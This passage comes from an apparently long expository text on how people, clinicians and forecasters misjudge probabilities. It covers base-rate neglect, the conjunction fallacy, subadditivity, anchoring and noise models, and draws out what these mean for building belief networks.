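Two different mistakes lead to an answer of 95%. One is base-rate neglect. Someone who ignores how rare the disease is, in effect treating it as equally likely to be present or absent, gets 1/(1 + 0.05), or about 95%. The other is confusing P(A|B) with P(B|A). Because only 5% of healthy people test positive, someone may conclude that only 5% of people who test positive are healthy. The clinicians also estimated the chance of disease after a negative result, and their median answer was 5%. The correct answer is zero whatever the base rate, because this test never misses the disease, so base-rate neglect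 cannot explain the error. Many of them may have read "95%" as the share of all results that are correct.

The survey also described four ordinary patients. For each, the clinicians estimated the chance of disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one, and a panel of physicians worked out the correct ranges from published research. Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023) later calculated how far these estimates were, on average, from the research figures in *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*.

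| Condition and test | Before test: research (%) | Before test: median answer (%) | After positive: research (%) | After positive: median answer (%) | Mean error before / after positive / after negative (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, chest X-ray | 25–42 | 80 | 46–65 | 95 | 47 / 38 / 40 |
| Breast cancer, mammogram | 0.2–0.3 | 5 | 3–9 | 50 | 8 / 48 / 11 |
| Reduced blood flow to the heart, stress test | 1–4.4 | 10 | 2–11 | 70 | 12 / 56 / 9 |
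| Urinary infection, culture | 0–1 | 20 | 0–8.3 | 80 | 32 / 62 / 12 |

The twelve mean errors average 31 points. Five are between 8 and 12 points, and the other seven are between 32 and 62. Even the small errors are proportionally large. For example, the median estimate of 5% before a mammogram is about 20 times the research figure.

The urinary case probably overstates the problem. The patient had bacteria in his urine but no urinary pain or difficulty, which doctors do not count as an infection, so some of the gap may come from disagreement about what to call an infection. The pneumonia answers are harder to dismiss. After a clear X-ray, 72.5% of the clinicians said they would still prescribe antibiotics, which is consistent with their high estimates.

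To find which step went wrong, Morgan and colleagues also divided each clinician's odds after the test by their odds before it, which gives the weight the clinician put on the result. After a positive mammogram the median weight was 44, while the research supports 13 to 33. That weight was too high, but the clinicians' overestimate of the starting probability contributed more to the error. Applying a weight of 44 to the correct starting probability of 0.25% gives about 10%, which is close to the range the research supports and far from the 50% they stated. For the stress test, the weight alone was enough to cause a large error. The clinicians gave a positive result a weight of 21, while the research supports 2 to 2.7, and even from the correct starting probability of 2.7% that leads to 37%.

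Doctors elsewhere make the same errors. Ataç, Küçükali and colleagues (2024) interviewed 414 family physicians in Istanbul for *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*. The physicians' median answers to the question about the rare disease were again 95% and 5%. They put the chance of breast cancer before a mammogram at 10%.

A belief network avoids part of this problem because it takes the base rate and the test's properties as separate inputs and applies Bayes' rule itself. But an expert can still confuse the two conditional probabilities while filling in a table. Since P(A|B) × P(B) equals P(B|A) × P(A), P(A|B) must be larger than P(B|A) if A is more common than B. A program with all four numbers can check this. *Knowledge Acquisition from Multiple Experts* reports that groups got this ordering right more often than individuals did.

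### Combined events

The chance that two things both happen cannot exceed the chance that one of them does. People who judge the combination to be more likely commit the conjunction fallacy. In the best-known example, from *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983), 142 students read a description of Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about social justice as a student. When asked whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, 85% chose the second.

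Experts made the same mistake. Internists ranked symptoms by how likely a patient was to have them, and one option paired a very unusual symptom with a typical one. Averaged over five problems, 91% of the internists ranked the pair as more likely than the unusual symptom alone.

Most of these experiments used rankings, which do not show how large the error is in percentage points. Two of the exceptions concern forecasts. Students gave a 2.2% chance that a flood in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in the next year, while other students gave 3.1% to a California earthquake causing such a flood. Professional forecasters gave 0.14% to a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union, while a second group gave 0.47% to the same break together with a Russian invasion of Poland. Both errors are less than a percentage point, but the second group of forecasters'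 estimate was more than three times the first's, when it should have been no higher.

The error could be much larger for more likely events. *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy*, a study of number sense and probability judgment, reports that people often estimate the chance of a combination by taking a weighted average of the chances of its parts. If two independent events have chances of 0.05 and 0.9, the chance of both is 0.045, but an equally weighted average gives 0.475, which is 43 percentage points too high. Averaging cannot be the whole explanation, because an average always lies between the chances of the parts, and in one of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, about a runner, 48% of the students ranked a combination as more likely than either of its parts.

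A belief network calculates the probability of two events occurring together by multiplying the probability of the first by the probability of the second given the first. The result can never exceed the probability of the first event, and nobody has to judge the combination directly. The conjunction fallacy enters when a builder represents a detailed scenario as a single variable and asks an expert how likely it is.

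### Lists of alternatives

In an experiment on causes of death in the United States, people put the chance that a death was due to cancer at 18%, to a heart attack at 22% and to any other natural cause at 33%, for a total of 73%. Other people judged the chance of death from any natural cause, which covers the same deaths, and said 58%. This pattern, in which the estimates for the parts add up to more than the estimate for the whole, is called subadditivity.

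Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler explained such results in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves, and that a description seems more likely when it lists specific possibilities. Naming a possibility can remind people of it or draw their attention to it.

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found the same effect in doctors. They described a young woman with abdominal pain and asked 59 hospital doctors for the chances of various diagnoses. Half of the doctors had a list of two diagnoses and "none of the above", and gave that last option 50%. The others had three more diagnoses, and gave these and "none of the above" 69% in total. Leaving out the three diagnoses also raised the estimate for gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, from 16% to 31%.

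In a second experiment, 52 expert physicians each estimated the probability of one of four outcomes for a man who had just had a heart attack. The average estimates were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for dying later but within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living more than ten years. Exactly one of these outcomes must happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100%, but the average estimates add up to 164%.

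Support theory can reproduce a total of this size. Suppose the evidence supports four outcomes equally, with a strength of 1 each. A doctor judging one of them compares it with "something else", which should have a strength of 3 but has only 1.5 if the doctor gives the unnamed outcomes half their proper weight. The judged probability is then 1/(1 + 1.5) = 0.40 instead of 0.25, and judging all four outcomes this way gives a total of 160%.

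The excess usually disappears when there are only two possibilities. One group of medical students put a patient's chance of surviving his hospital stay at 78%, and another put his chance of dying there at 21%, for a total of 99%. But the security officials Friedman studied gave estimates for opposite questions that added up to more than 100%.

The total probability that people assign to competing possibilities also depends on the evidence. In *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997) asked 115 people to estimate the probability that a student was majoring in each of four social sciences, given one course the student had taken. Only 7 people gave probabilities that added up to 100% or less. The totals were higher when the course was typical of social science students, because such a course made all four majors look more plausible.

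### Rare events

An error in percentage points is not very informative when an event is very rare. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues asked 74 people how many Americans die a year from each of about 40 causes. To give them a sense of scale, they told one group that motor vehicle accidents kill 50,000 people a year, and the other that electrocution kills 1,000. The table shows some of the average estimates. They are geometric means, which are less sensitive to a few extreme answers than ordinary averages are.

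| Cause | Recorded deaths a year | Estimate, group told 50,000 | Estimate, group told 1,000 | Error in the first group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 88 | too high by a factor of 190 |
| Tornadoes | 90 | 688 | 463 | too high by a factor of 8 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 3,691 | too low by a factor of 2 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 1,019 | too low by a factor of 18 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 21,503 | too low by a factor of 28 |

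The United States had about 205 million people at the time, so the yearly chance of dying of heart disease was 0.36%. The estimate implies 0.013%, an error of about a third of a percentage point. For botulism the chance was about 1 in 100 million, so an error of 0.1 would be ten million times the true probability. A range of plus or minus 0.1 is useless for probabilities this small. The factor by which an estimate is off matters more than the absolute difference, because the expected loss from a rare disaster is proportional to its probability.

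People overestimated the rarest causes of death and underestimated the common ones, a pattern that random error in the answers can also contribute to. Publicity also distorted the estimates. Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed in *Availability* that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In the local newspaper that Lichtenstein and colleagues examined, homicide deaths appeared 9.6 times as often as suicides, although homicide killed about 23% fewer people. Both groups of participants estimated that homicide killed more people than suicide.

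Warning people about these distortions did not help. The researchers asked new participants to improve on the earlier wrong answers for 19 pairs of causes. Some participants also read an explanation of how publicity and memorable cases distort such judgments. On average, 53.8% of their answers were closer to the truth than the old ones, compared with 52.4% for participants who did not read it.

### Anchoring

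Anchoring pulls people's estimates toward a number they have in mind when they start. Lichtenstein and colleagues say it may explain why the two groups in the lethal events study gave different estimates. Both groups started from figures close to the truth, but the group that heard 50,000 gave higher estimates for 34 of the 41 causes of death. Its average estimates were typically about twice as high as the other group's, and more than four times as high for botulism.

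The study did not cover probabilities in the middle of the scale, so the size of the effect there is unclear. If an anchor doubled the odds there too, it would move an answer of 0.5 to 0.67. This is a reason to be careful with software that displays a suggested value before the expert answers.

### Artificial tasks and better formats

*Bias in human judgement under uncertainty?* (Ayton and Pascoe, 1995) reviews the criticism of this research for an audience of expert-system builders. One complaint is that psychologists choose very simple tasks so that they can calculate a right answer, and then draw conclusions about human reasoning in general.

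People can give new evidence too little weight, an error researchers called conservatism. In experiments from the 1960s, people knew that one bag held 70 red and 30 blue poker chips and another held 30 red and 70 blue. They watched an experimenter draw chips from one of the bags and estimated how likely each bag was. After two red chips, the odds for the mostly red bag are (0.7/0.3)², or 5.4 to 1, a probability of 0.84. People's estimates moved in the right direction but not far enough. When the bags were almost alike, their estimates could move too far instead. Base-rate neglect also gives new evidence too much weight, so neither error is a fixed property of human judgment.

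Another criticism is that people do better with counts than with percentages. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) cites a meta-analysis in which 4% of people solved problems like the one about the rare disease with percentages and 24% with counts such as "10 out of 100". Many of those who failed had turned the counts back into percentages. In *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, counts raised medical students' success from 7% to 45%. Tree diagrams help further. In *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning*, 42% of people succeeded with counts in a text and 60% with counts in a tree diagram.

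Psychologists disagree about why people solve Bayesian problems more easily with counts than with percentages. Some argue that the mind evolved to deal with counts of things it encountered. Others think that counts merely make it easier to see which group is part of which. Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson point out in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (2026) that training also helps, and that a minority of people solve these problems with percentages and no help.

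This dispute matters less for a belief network, because people in these experiments had every number they needed but failed to combine them correctly, which a program does without error. Using counts does not tell a clinician a base rate they don't know. People in the lethal events study estimated counts and were still wrong by factors of 20 or more.

Asking for counts instead of percentages reduces the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. 65% of the students gave a higher figure for the second question. This fell to 25% when the questions asked for the number of men out of 100, and to 11% among students who first estimated how many were over 55.

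Other critics think that people misunderstand the question. *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy* lists misread wording among the main explanations, and notes that none has won general acceptance. Misreading cannot explain every case. In a dice game that did not mention probability, 65% of students playing for real money bet on a sequence of rolls when they could have bet on a shorter sequence contained within it, which was more likely to come up. Choosing questions at random made overconfidence disappear in the experiment with German cities, but it does not seem to reduce the conjunction fallacy.

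The clinicians' overestimates also hold up fairly well against these objections. The patients were of kinds that primary care doctors see regularly, and the survey questions were not puzzles that depended on one particular wording. According to *Support Theory*, subadditivity is weaker for counts than for probabilities but still present.

### Errors with a predictable direction

An error that reliably goes one way can be corrected, or avoided by asking a different question. Direct estimates of the probability of combined events tend to be too high, and asking for the probabilities of the parts avoids the problem. Base-rate neglect makes rare causes look too likely and common causes too unlikely. If a cause has a base rate of 90% and the evidence is twice as likely when the cause is present as when it is absent, the right probability is 95%, but someone who ignores the base rate says 67%.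 The remedy is to take base rates from records where they exist and let the program combine them with the evidence.

The probabilities in a list have a known correct total, so a program can detect the error and rescale them. The physicians' 14, 26, 55 and 69% become about 9, 16, 34 and 42%. Rescaling corrects the total, but the individual probabilities may still be wrong, and it doesn't account for possibilities missing from the list. The builder should name the alternatives at a similar level of detail before asking for numbers.

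Anchoring pulls answers towards the starting number, so its direction is predictable only if someone recorded that number. In the lethal events study, Lichtenstein and colleagues fitted a curve for each group that relates its average estimates to the recorded deaths. Reading the curve backwards gives a corrected estimate. An estimate of 1,000 deaths is corrected to roughly 1,000 using the curve for the group told the number of deaths from motor vehicle accidents, but to about 3,700 using the curve for the group told the number from electrocution, so a correction fitted to one way of asking can be wrong by a factor of almost four for another.

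## Random variation between answers to the same question

Noise has no direction of its own, so a builder cannot subtract it like a bias. But it can still produce errors in a particular direction, and some researchers think it causes part of the overconfidence and subadditivity found in experiments.

### The size of the scatter

*How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) describes a 1998 experiment by Skånér, Strender and Bring. They gave 27 general practitioners written descriptions of patients, with details such as age, sex and earlier heart attacks, and asked for the probability of heart failure. Five of the 45 cases came up twice. A doctor's two answers to the same case differed by 10 points or less 62% of the time, by 11 to 20 points 25% of the time, and by more than 20 points 13% of the time.

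These figures imply that one doctor's answers to the same question varied with a standard deviation of roughly 8 to 9 percentage points. If each answer has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation s, the difference between two answers has a standard deviation of 1.41s. Then 62% of differences fall within 10 points if s is about 8 points, and 87% fall within 20 points if s is about 9. The true figure may be higher, because a doctor who recognised a repeated case could have given the earlier answer again.

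People who work from the same kind of information also differ from one another. In *Individual Differences in the Perception of Probability*, Khaw, Stevens and Woodford (2021) analysed data from 11 people who each watched 10,000 draws of red and green rings from a box on a screen. They repeatedly stated the probability that the next ring would be green, and earned more if they were accurate. The share of green rings changed occasionally without warning. Because the participants knew how these changes worked, the researchers could calculate the best possible answer from the rings each person had seen.

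A straight line fitted to each person's answers relates the log-odds of the stated probability to the log-odds of the best answer. The scatter around the line had a standard deviation of 0.44 for the steadiest person and 1.21 for the least steady. An upward error of one standard deviation would move an answer of 0.5 to 0.61 for the steadiest person and 0.77 for the least steady. Some of this scatter is probably not random, because it also includes anything about a person's method that a straight line misses, such as reacting late to new rings.

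The fitted lines also differed from person to person. Their slopes ran from 0.41, which pulls answers strongly towards 0.5, to 1.82, which pushes them towards 0 and 1. When the best answer was 0.9, the eleven people's typical answers, calculated from their fitted lines, ranged from 0.68 to 0.99, with a standard deviation of about 0.09. People with steep slopes in the first half of the sessions tended to have them in the second half (a correlation of 0.59), and the amount of scatter was even more stable (0.86). The average slope was 1.03, so the group as a whole looked almost unbiased although nearly every member was biased. Khaw and colleagues warn that, with so few people, the biases might not cancel out in another group.

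Scatter also depends on where the answer lies on the scale. In an experiment described in *Noise in Cognition*, people repeatedly estimated what share of the objects on a screen were of a certain kind. Their answers varied most around 0.5 and less towards the ends, and a later study found the same for estimates from memory. *A unified explanation of variability and bias in human probability judgments* (Sundh, Zhu and colleagues) explains this pattern by supposing that people call to mind a small number of cases, N, and count how many fit. The variance of the answer is then p(1 − p)/N. With ten cases, the standard deviation is 0.16 for a probability of 0.5, 0.09 for 0.9 and 0.03 for 0.99. A single "plus or minus" figure for the whole scale would therefore be too small in the middle or too large at the ends.

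### Misread memories

Costello and Watts (2014) showed in *Surprisingly Rational* how unbiased noise can bias an estimate. They imagine a judge who reasons correctly but sometimes misreads her memory. Suppose she wants to estimate the probability that it rains on a given day, and remembers m days, of which T were rainy. Each memory has a flag, 1 for rain and 0 for no rain. If she read every flag correctly, her estimate would be P = T/m.

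Now let her misread each flag with a small probability d, which is the same for both kinds of flag. On average she reads T(1 − d) of the rainy days correctly as rainy, and mistakes (m − T)d of the dry days for rainy ones. Adding these and dividing by m gives her expected estimate:

expected estimate = P(1 − d) + (1 − P)d = P + d − 2dP.

If P = 0.9 and d = 0.1, then 90 of 100 remembered days were rainy, and she reads 81 of those correctly. She also misreads one of the 10 dry days as rainy. Her count is 82, so her estimate is 0.82 on average instead of 0.9. The estimate is too low because she is equally likely to misread any flag, and there are nine times as many rainy flags as dry ones.

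The same misreading turns 0.1 into 0.18 and leaves 0.5 unchanged. In general, it multiplies the distance from 0.5 by 1 − 2d. Psychologists call this shift towards 0.5 "conservatism", a word they also use for giving new evidence too little weight.

Subadditivity follows from the same formula. Suppose a judge separately estimates the probabilities of n mutually exclusive possibilities, whose true probabilities add up to P. The formula includes d once per estimate, so the estimates add up to P + nd − 2dP on average. A single estimate of the whole averages P + d − 2dP. The separate estimates therefore add up to (n − 1)d more than the single estimate on average, and this excess grows with n.

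If the n possibilities cover everything that can happen, their estimates should add up to 1 + (n − 2)d. For two possibilities the total is 1, which fits the medical students whose estimates of survival and death in hospital added up to 99%. For four possibilities the total is 1 + 2d. The physicians who judged four outcomes of a heart attack reached 164%, which requires d = 0.32. The people who judged causes of death gave three parts a total 15 points above the whole, which requires only d = 0.075. The noise rate would therefore have to vary a great deal between tasks. No value of d can explain why Friedman's security officials gave opposite statements a total of 110%, so their lean towards "true" must have some other source.

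Costello and Watts tested the model without needing to know any true probabilities. They asked 83 people about the weather on a random day in Ireland. For 12 pairs of conditions, such as cloudy and cold, each person estimated the chance of the first, the second, both together, and at least one of them. Probability theory requires that

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0.

In the model, this sum adds two d's and subtracts two, so it should also average 0 when computed from people's estimates. The actual average was 0.66 on a 100-point scale, even though the same people rated the combination as more likely than one of its parts in 49% of cases. The model also allows for that, since two noisy estimates can come out in the wrong order by chance.

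A second experiment, with 66 students and 9 pairs, measured d itself. Some sums that should equal zero leave one d over, such as

P(cold and windy) + P(cold and not windy) − P(cold).

The students' answers to four sums of this type averaged 22.5, 26.5, 26.2 and 25.4 points, about 25 overall. Two longer sums that leave 2d over averaged 49 and 53, so the estimate of d is about 0.25. Students with a higher d also put combinations and their parts in the wrong order more often. A misreading rate of 0.25 turns a true 0.9 into 0.70 and a true 0.7 into 0.60, errors of 0.2 and 0.1. The first kind of test went less well this time. The sum that had averaged 0.66 now averaged −3.9, and a similar one averaged 3.8.

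The model does not easily explain very high error rates. Random variation alone would lead people to judge a combination of events more probable than one of those events no more than half the time, but 85% of the students made this error in the Linda problem. Costello and Watts reply that special features of that problem raised the rate, and that rates in better-controlled experiments are between 10% and 50%.

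Their data also give a rough measure of scatter. The four-term sum had a standard deviation of 27 points across people and pairs. If the errors in the four answers are independent and equally large, each answer has a standard deviation of half that, about 14 points, which is more than the doctors showed. The model produces far less scatter with the settings Costello and Watts used in their simulations, 100 memories and a d of 0.25. The variance of an estimate is d(1 − d)/m, where m is the number of memories, so the standard deviation is only about 4 points. To reach 14, the simulated judge could have only about ten memories, unless noise enters in other ways, as Costello and Watts think likely. Their formula also gives every event the same variance, whereas studies find that answers scatter most near 0.5.

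### Small samples and prior beliefs

If people do rely on so few cases, a pull towards 0.5 may be sensible. *The Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sanborn and Chater, 2020) gives the example of a fairground game in which players throw balls at a coconut. Someone who remembers only one throw, a hit, would be foolish to conclude that every throw hits. In the paper's model, a judge adds b imaginary successes and b imaginary failures to the real cases before calculating the share of successes. This amounts to starting with a prior, a belief about which probabilities are likely before seeing any cases. With b = 1, one hit in one throw gives an estimate of (1 + 1)/(1 + 2), or two thirds.

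The average estimate is the same as in the misreading model, with d = b/(N + 2b). A judge who recalls eight cases and uses b = 1 has d = 1/10, so her estimate of a true probability of 0.9 averages (7.2 + 1)/10 = 0.82. If all true probabilities are equally likely, the adjustment cuts her average squared error from 0.021 to 0.017.

The two models predict the same average answer, so only the scatter of repeated answers can distinguish them. In the misreading model, errors enter before the judge counts, so for eight cases and an average answer of 0.82 the standard deviation is √(0.82 × 0.18/8), or about 0.14. In the Bayesian sampler, the judge adjusts the answer after counting, which shrinks both the scatter and the distance from 0.5, so the standard deviation is 0.8 × √(0.9 × 0.1/8), or about 0.08. Sundh and colleagues compared the averages and variances of repeated answers in old and new experiments,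 and the results favoured the Bayesian sampler.

In the Bayesian sampler, the bias shrinks as the judge thinks of more cases. With b = 1, d falls from 0.1 at eight cases to 0.025 at 38. If misreading causes the bias instead, thinking of more cases makes her answers vary less but leaves them centred on 0.82.

The sampler does not fit all the evidence either. Zhu and colleagues estimated b from how often British texts use phrases such as "likely" and "doubtful", and got 0.27. If people used that prior, d could not exceed 0.175 even for a judge who recalled a single case, well below the 0.25 in the weather experiment. Tee, Sundh and colleagues (2024) asked people about dice rolls in five experiments and found a pull towards low values instead of towards 0.5, with the most scatter below 0.5. The sampler can reproduce this with a lopsided prior but not with a symmetric one. According to *The Autocorrelated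 Bayesian Sampler*, which extends the model, the original version does not explain why merely naming typical examples in a description makes an event seem more likely.

Tong, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function*, place the noise earlier, in how the brain represents a probability. They suppose that the brain combines a noisy signal of the probability with a prior to form a best guess. When they estimated the signal's precision at each point of the scale from the data, it was most precise near 0 and 1. Noise of constant size in log-odds behaves the same way, since an error that turns 0.5 into 0.6 turns 0.99 into only 0.993. The misreading model with d = 0.25 gives impossible events an average estimate of 0.25, whereas the distortion that Tong and colleagues set out to explain disappears at 0 and 1.

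Their main data came from 86 people who judged what percentage of the dots in a picture had a certain colour. Their model also predicted people's lottery prices and choices between gambles better than older models did, including one that assumes noisy log-odds and a fixed anchor. It also did better on held-back data and after a penalty for its many parameters, which are two checks on whether its extra flexibility gave it an unfair advantage.

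In a new experiment, Tong and colleagues showed 26 people pictures in which the share of dots clustered around two values. The answers moved towards both values, so the pull need not be towards 0.5. An expert's errors may likewise lean towards the rates she meets most often in her work. The scatter in the dot data dipped near 0.5, where the formula p(1 − p)/N is largest. Tong and colleagues explain the dip by people's strong expectation of half-and-half pictures, which makes their answers cluster near 0.5. People may have no such expectation about diseases or closed roads.

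### How noise can look like overconfidence

These models predict that people are too cautious, while most calibration studies found them too sure. In 1994 Erev, Wallsten and Budescu showed that both patterns can appear in the same set of answers, depending on how the researcher groups them. Calibration studies group the questions by stated probability, while studies of conservatism group them by true probability, for example by averaging the answers to all the questions with a true probability of 0.9.

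Suppose that across many questions the true log-odds follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 (a probability of 0.5) and a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of the true probabilities lie between 0.27 and 0.73. An unbiased judge states the true log-odds plus random noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

When she says 0.9, the stated log-odds are 2.20. Half of the variance in her answers comes from the truth and half from noise, so the best estimate of the true log-odds is half the stated value, 1.10, which corresponds to a probability of 0.75. The true log-odds still vary around that estimate with a variance of 0.5, and because the probability scale is compressed towards 1, the average true probability is slightly lower, so events she calls 90% likely happen about 73% of the time. Extreme true probabilities are rare in this setting, so many of her 0.9s are answers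 about events with moderate probabilities, pushed up by noise.

If we start from the true probability instead, she looks underconfident. When the true probability is 0.9, her log-odds are right on average, but noise of one standard deviation moves her answer up to 0.96 or down to 0.77. The drop is larger than the rise, so her average answer is 0.87.

| Probability | Average true probability when she states this | Average answer when this is true |
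|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| 0.7 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.98 |

The middle column is the relevant one for a belief network because the program receives only the stated number, not the true one. The recalibration rules given later use the stated value for the same reason.

The size of the effect depends on how large the noise is compared with the spread of the truths. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1, a stated 0.9 corresponds to 0.84. Standard deviations between 0.5 and 1 are realistic if the people in the ring experiment are typical. Noise alone is unlikely to explain the 33-point gap at 90% for Friedman's officials, because its variance would have to be almost seven times the variance of the truths. Noise also cannot explain the caution of the Canadian intelligence analysts, who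 were too cautious even when Mandel and Barnes grouped their forecasts by stated probability. Their caution must have outweighed whatever noise there was.

### Noise in forecasting tournaments

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) used data from the Good Judgment Project to estimate how much each kind of error reduces accuracy. An example with coins shows how its BIN model separates information from noise. A forecaster has to give the probability that two tosses both come up heads. If she learns the result of the first toss, she will say 0 after tails and 0.5 after heads, and this variation is useful because it follows the outcome. If she sees an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first one, she will also say 0 or 0.5, and her average will still be a correct 0.25, but the variation is noise because it has nothing to do with the outcome.

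The model treats each forecaster's evidence as a number on a scale with no upper or lower limit. Bias is how much too high or too low this number is on average, information is how closely it follows the outcome, and noise is the rest of its variation. Satopää and colleagues analysed yes-or-no questions from 2011 to 2015, using the forecasts that stood 30 days before the answer was known. They recoded the questions so that "yes" always meant a change from the existing situation, which happened about 19% of the time. The table compares groups of forecasters on the same questions. Superforecasters are the 2% with the best records in the previous year, and they worked in their own teams.

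| Comparison | Brier score | Bias | Information | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, without and with training | 0.21 → 0.19 | 0.46 → 0.45 | 0.34 → 0.34 | 0.91 → 0.70 |
| Trained forecasters, alone and in teams | 0.19 → 0.14 | 0.42 → 0.31 | 0.31 → 0.45 | 0.77 → 0.54 |
| Untrained individuals and superforecasters | 0.19 → 0.08 | 0.36 → −0.09 | 0.32 → 0.60 | 1.02 → 0.28 |

Training was meant to remove biases such as base-rate neglect, but it worked by reducing noise and left bias and information almost unchanged. Satopää and colleagues estimate that eliminating noise would cut ordinary forecasters' Brier scores by about 50%, eliminating bias would cut them by about 25%, and perfect information would remove the remaining 25%.

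The 50% includes much of what calibration studies call overconfidence, as well as random variation. In the BIN model, bias means only that forecasts of change are too high or too low overall. Overconfidence counts as noise because noise spreads forecasts too far towards 0 and 1. A few people who were wrongly certain can also add a lot of noise, because Satopää and colleagues had to replace forecasts of 0 and 1 with 0.0001 and 0.9999, which lie very far out on the model's scale. They acknowledge that the noise may also include regular patterns that the model does not describe, although the model recovered the right values from simulated data.

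### Averaging several judges

If the errors of n answers are independent, averaging them divides the noise variance by n. Averaging answers from different people reduces the error more than averaging the same number from one person, because one person's bias stays. Suppose one person's answers have a standard deviation of 0.09, as the doctors' did, and the typical answers of different people also have a standard deviation of 0.09, as in the ring experiment. The two studies had little in common, so this is only an illustration. A single answer from a randomly chosen person is then off by about 0.13. Averaging four answers from that person reduces this to 0.10, and averaging one answer each from four people reduces it to 0.06.

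Asking the same person again may help even less than this suggests, because a person's successive estimates tend to resemble each other. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* lists this among the effects a model should explain. Averaging also doesn't remove an error that everyone shares. In the misreading model with d = 0.1, the average of a thousand people's answers is still 0.82 when the true probability is 0.9.

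Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, applied the BIN model to averages of tournament forecasts. Averaging the probabilities of untrained individuals reduced noise, which improved the Brier score by 0.07, but it also added bias and lost some information, which worsened the score by 0.02. The net gain of about 0.05 was roughly a quarter of the 0.19 to 0.21 that such forecasters scored alone. Increasing the crowd from 5 forecasters to 75 improved the score only slightly more, and the average stayed too close to 0.5.

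This pull towards 0.5 arises because probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 1. A forecaster whose noise-free answer would be 0.95 can err upwards by at most 0.05 but downwards by much more. The remedy is to average on a scale without end points. Satopää and colleagues used probits, which resemble log-odds but come from the normal distribution. The plain average of 0.6 and 0.99 is 0.80, while averaging their probits and converting back gives 0.90. In the tournament data, probit averaging reduced noise with almost none of the added bias. Dropping the most extreme forecasts before averaging also helped with untrained forecasters, but there is no principled way to decide in advance how many to drop.

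Both kinds of average treat all disagreement as noise. Sometimes people disagree because they know different things, and then the average is too cautious. If two doctors start from 0.5 and each reaches 0.7 from separate pieces of evidence, someone who had all the evidence would multiply the odds, 2.33 × 2.33, and arrive at 0.84, but the average is still 0.7. Satopää and colleagues also tested a method that estimates how much of the disagreement reflects different information and moves the combined forecast away from 0.5 accordingly. With only five forecasters, it did as well as the probit average, and overall it was the most accurate of the statistical methods that need no record of past performance. It did worse than the probit average when nearly all the forecasters came from one team, since they had already shared what they knew.

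The number of experts usually limits how much averaging can reduce the noise in a belief network's probabilities. Two doctors supplied the thousand probabilities in the oesophageal cancer network. Averaging two independent answers to each question would cut the noise by 29%, and halving it would take four doctors and four thousand answers in total.

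## Putting a belief into numbers or words

An expert with a steady, well-informed belief still has to record it in a form a program can store. She may round it, choose a word for it or set a dial on a screen, and each of these can add error. Rounding adds little, but words can add more than the 0.1 to 0.2 in the rule of thumb.

### Rounding

If the road manager's best estimate is 0.63, she will probably say 0.6 or 0.65. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, 2018) examined 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, whose volunteers could be as precise as they liked. Of these, 49% were multiples of 0.1 and another 25% were multiples of 0.05.

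Rounding a probability to the nearest 0.1 changes it by at most 0.05. If all errors in that range are equally likely, the rounding error has a standard deviation of 0.1/√12, or about 0.03. The variances of independent errors add, so if a doctor's repeated answers vary with a standard deviation of 0.09, rounding raises the total standard deviation only to about 0.095.

Rounding does more harm near 0 and 1. In the tournament data, 19% of the forecasts were exactly 0 or 1, and some of those forecasters probably believed something like 0.004 or 0.97. A belief network treats these numbers as exact. New evidence multiplies the odds, so a cause that an expert rounded down to 0 stays at 0 whatever the evidence. Asking experts "one case in how many?" about rare events avoids this rounding.

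Friedman and colleagues measured how much accuracy forecasts lose on a coarser scale. They took the forecasts of 1,832 people on 380 yes-or-no questions, rounded each forecast to the midpoint of its category, and recalculated the Brier scores. Two categories correspond to phrases such as "we assess", which mean only that something is more likely than not. Three correspond to low, moderate and high confidence. They tried seven categories with both equal steps and the unequal ranges that US intelligence guidance assigns to its phrases. The table gives the average increase in the Brier score per question.

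| Forecasters | Original Brier score | Seven official ranges | Seven equal steps | Three steps | Two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.189 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15% |
| Trained groups | 0.136 | 0.8% | 3.3% | 18% | 49% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% | 40% | 236% | 562% |
| Everyone | 0.153 | 0.7% | 1.9% | 12% | 31% |

The very large figures for superforecasters come partly from questions on which their scores were already close to zero. A forecast of 0.98 for an event that happens scores 0.0004. On a three-step scale, the 0.98 becomes 0.83, which scores 0.028, or 70 times as much. On the median question, a three-step scale made the superforecasters' scores 55% worse, and a two-step scale made them 142% worse.

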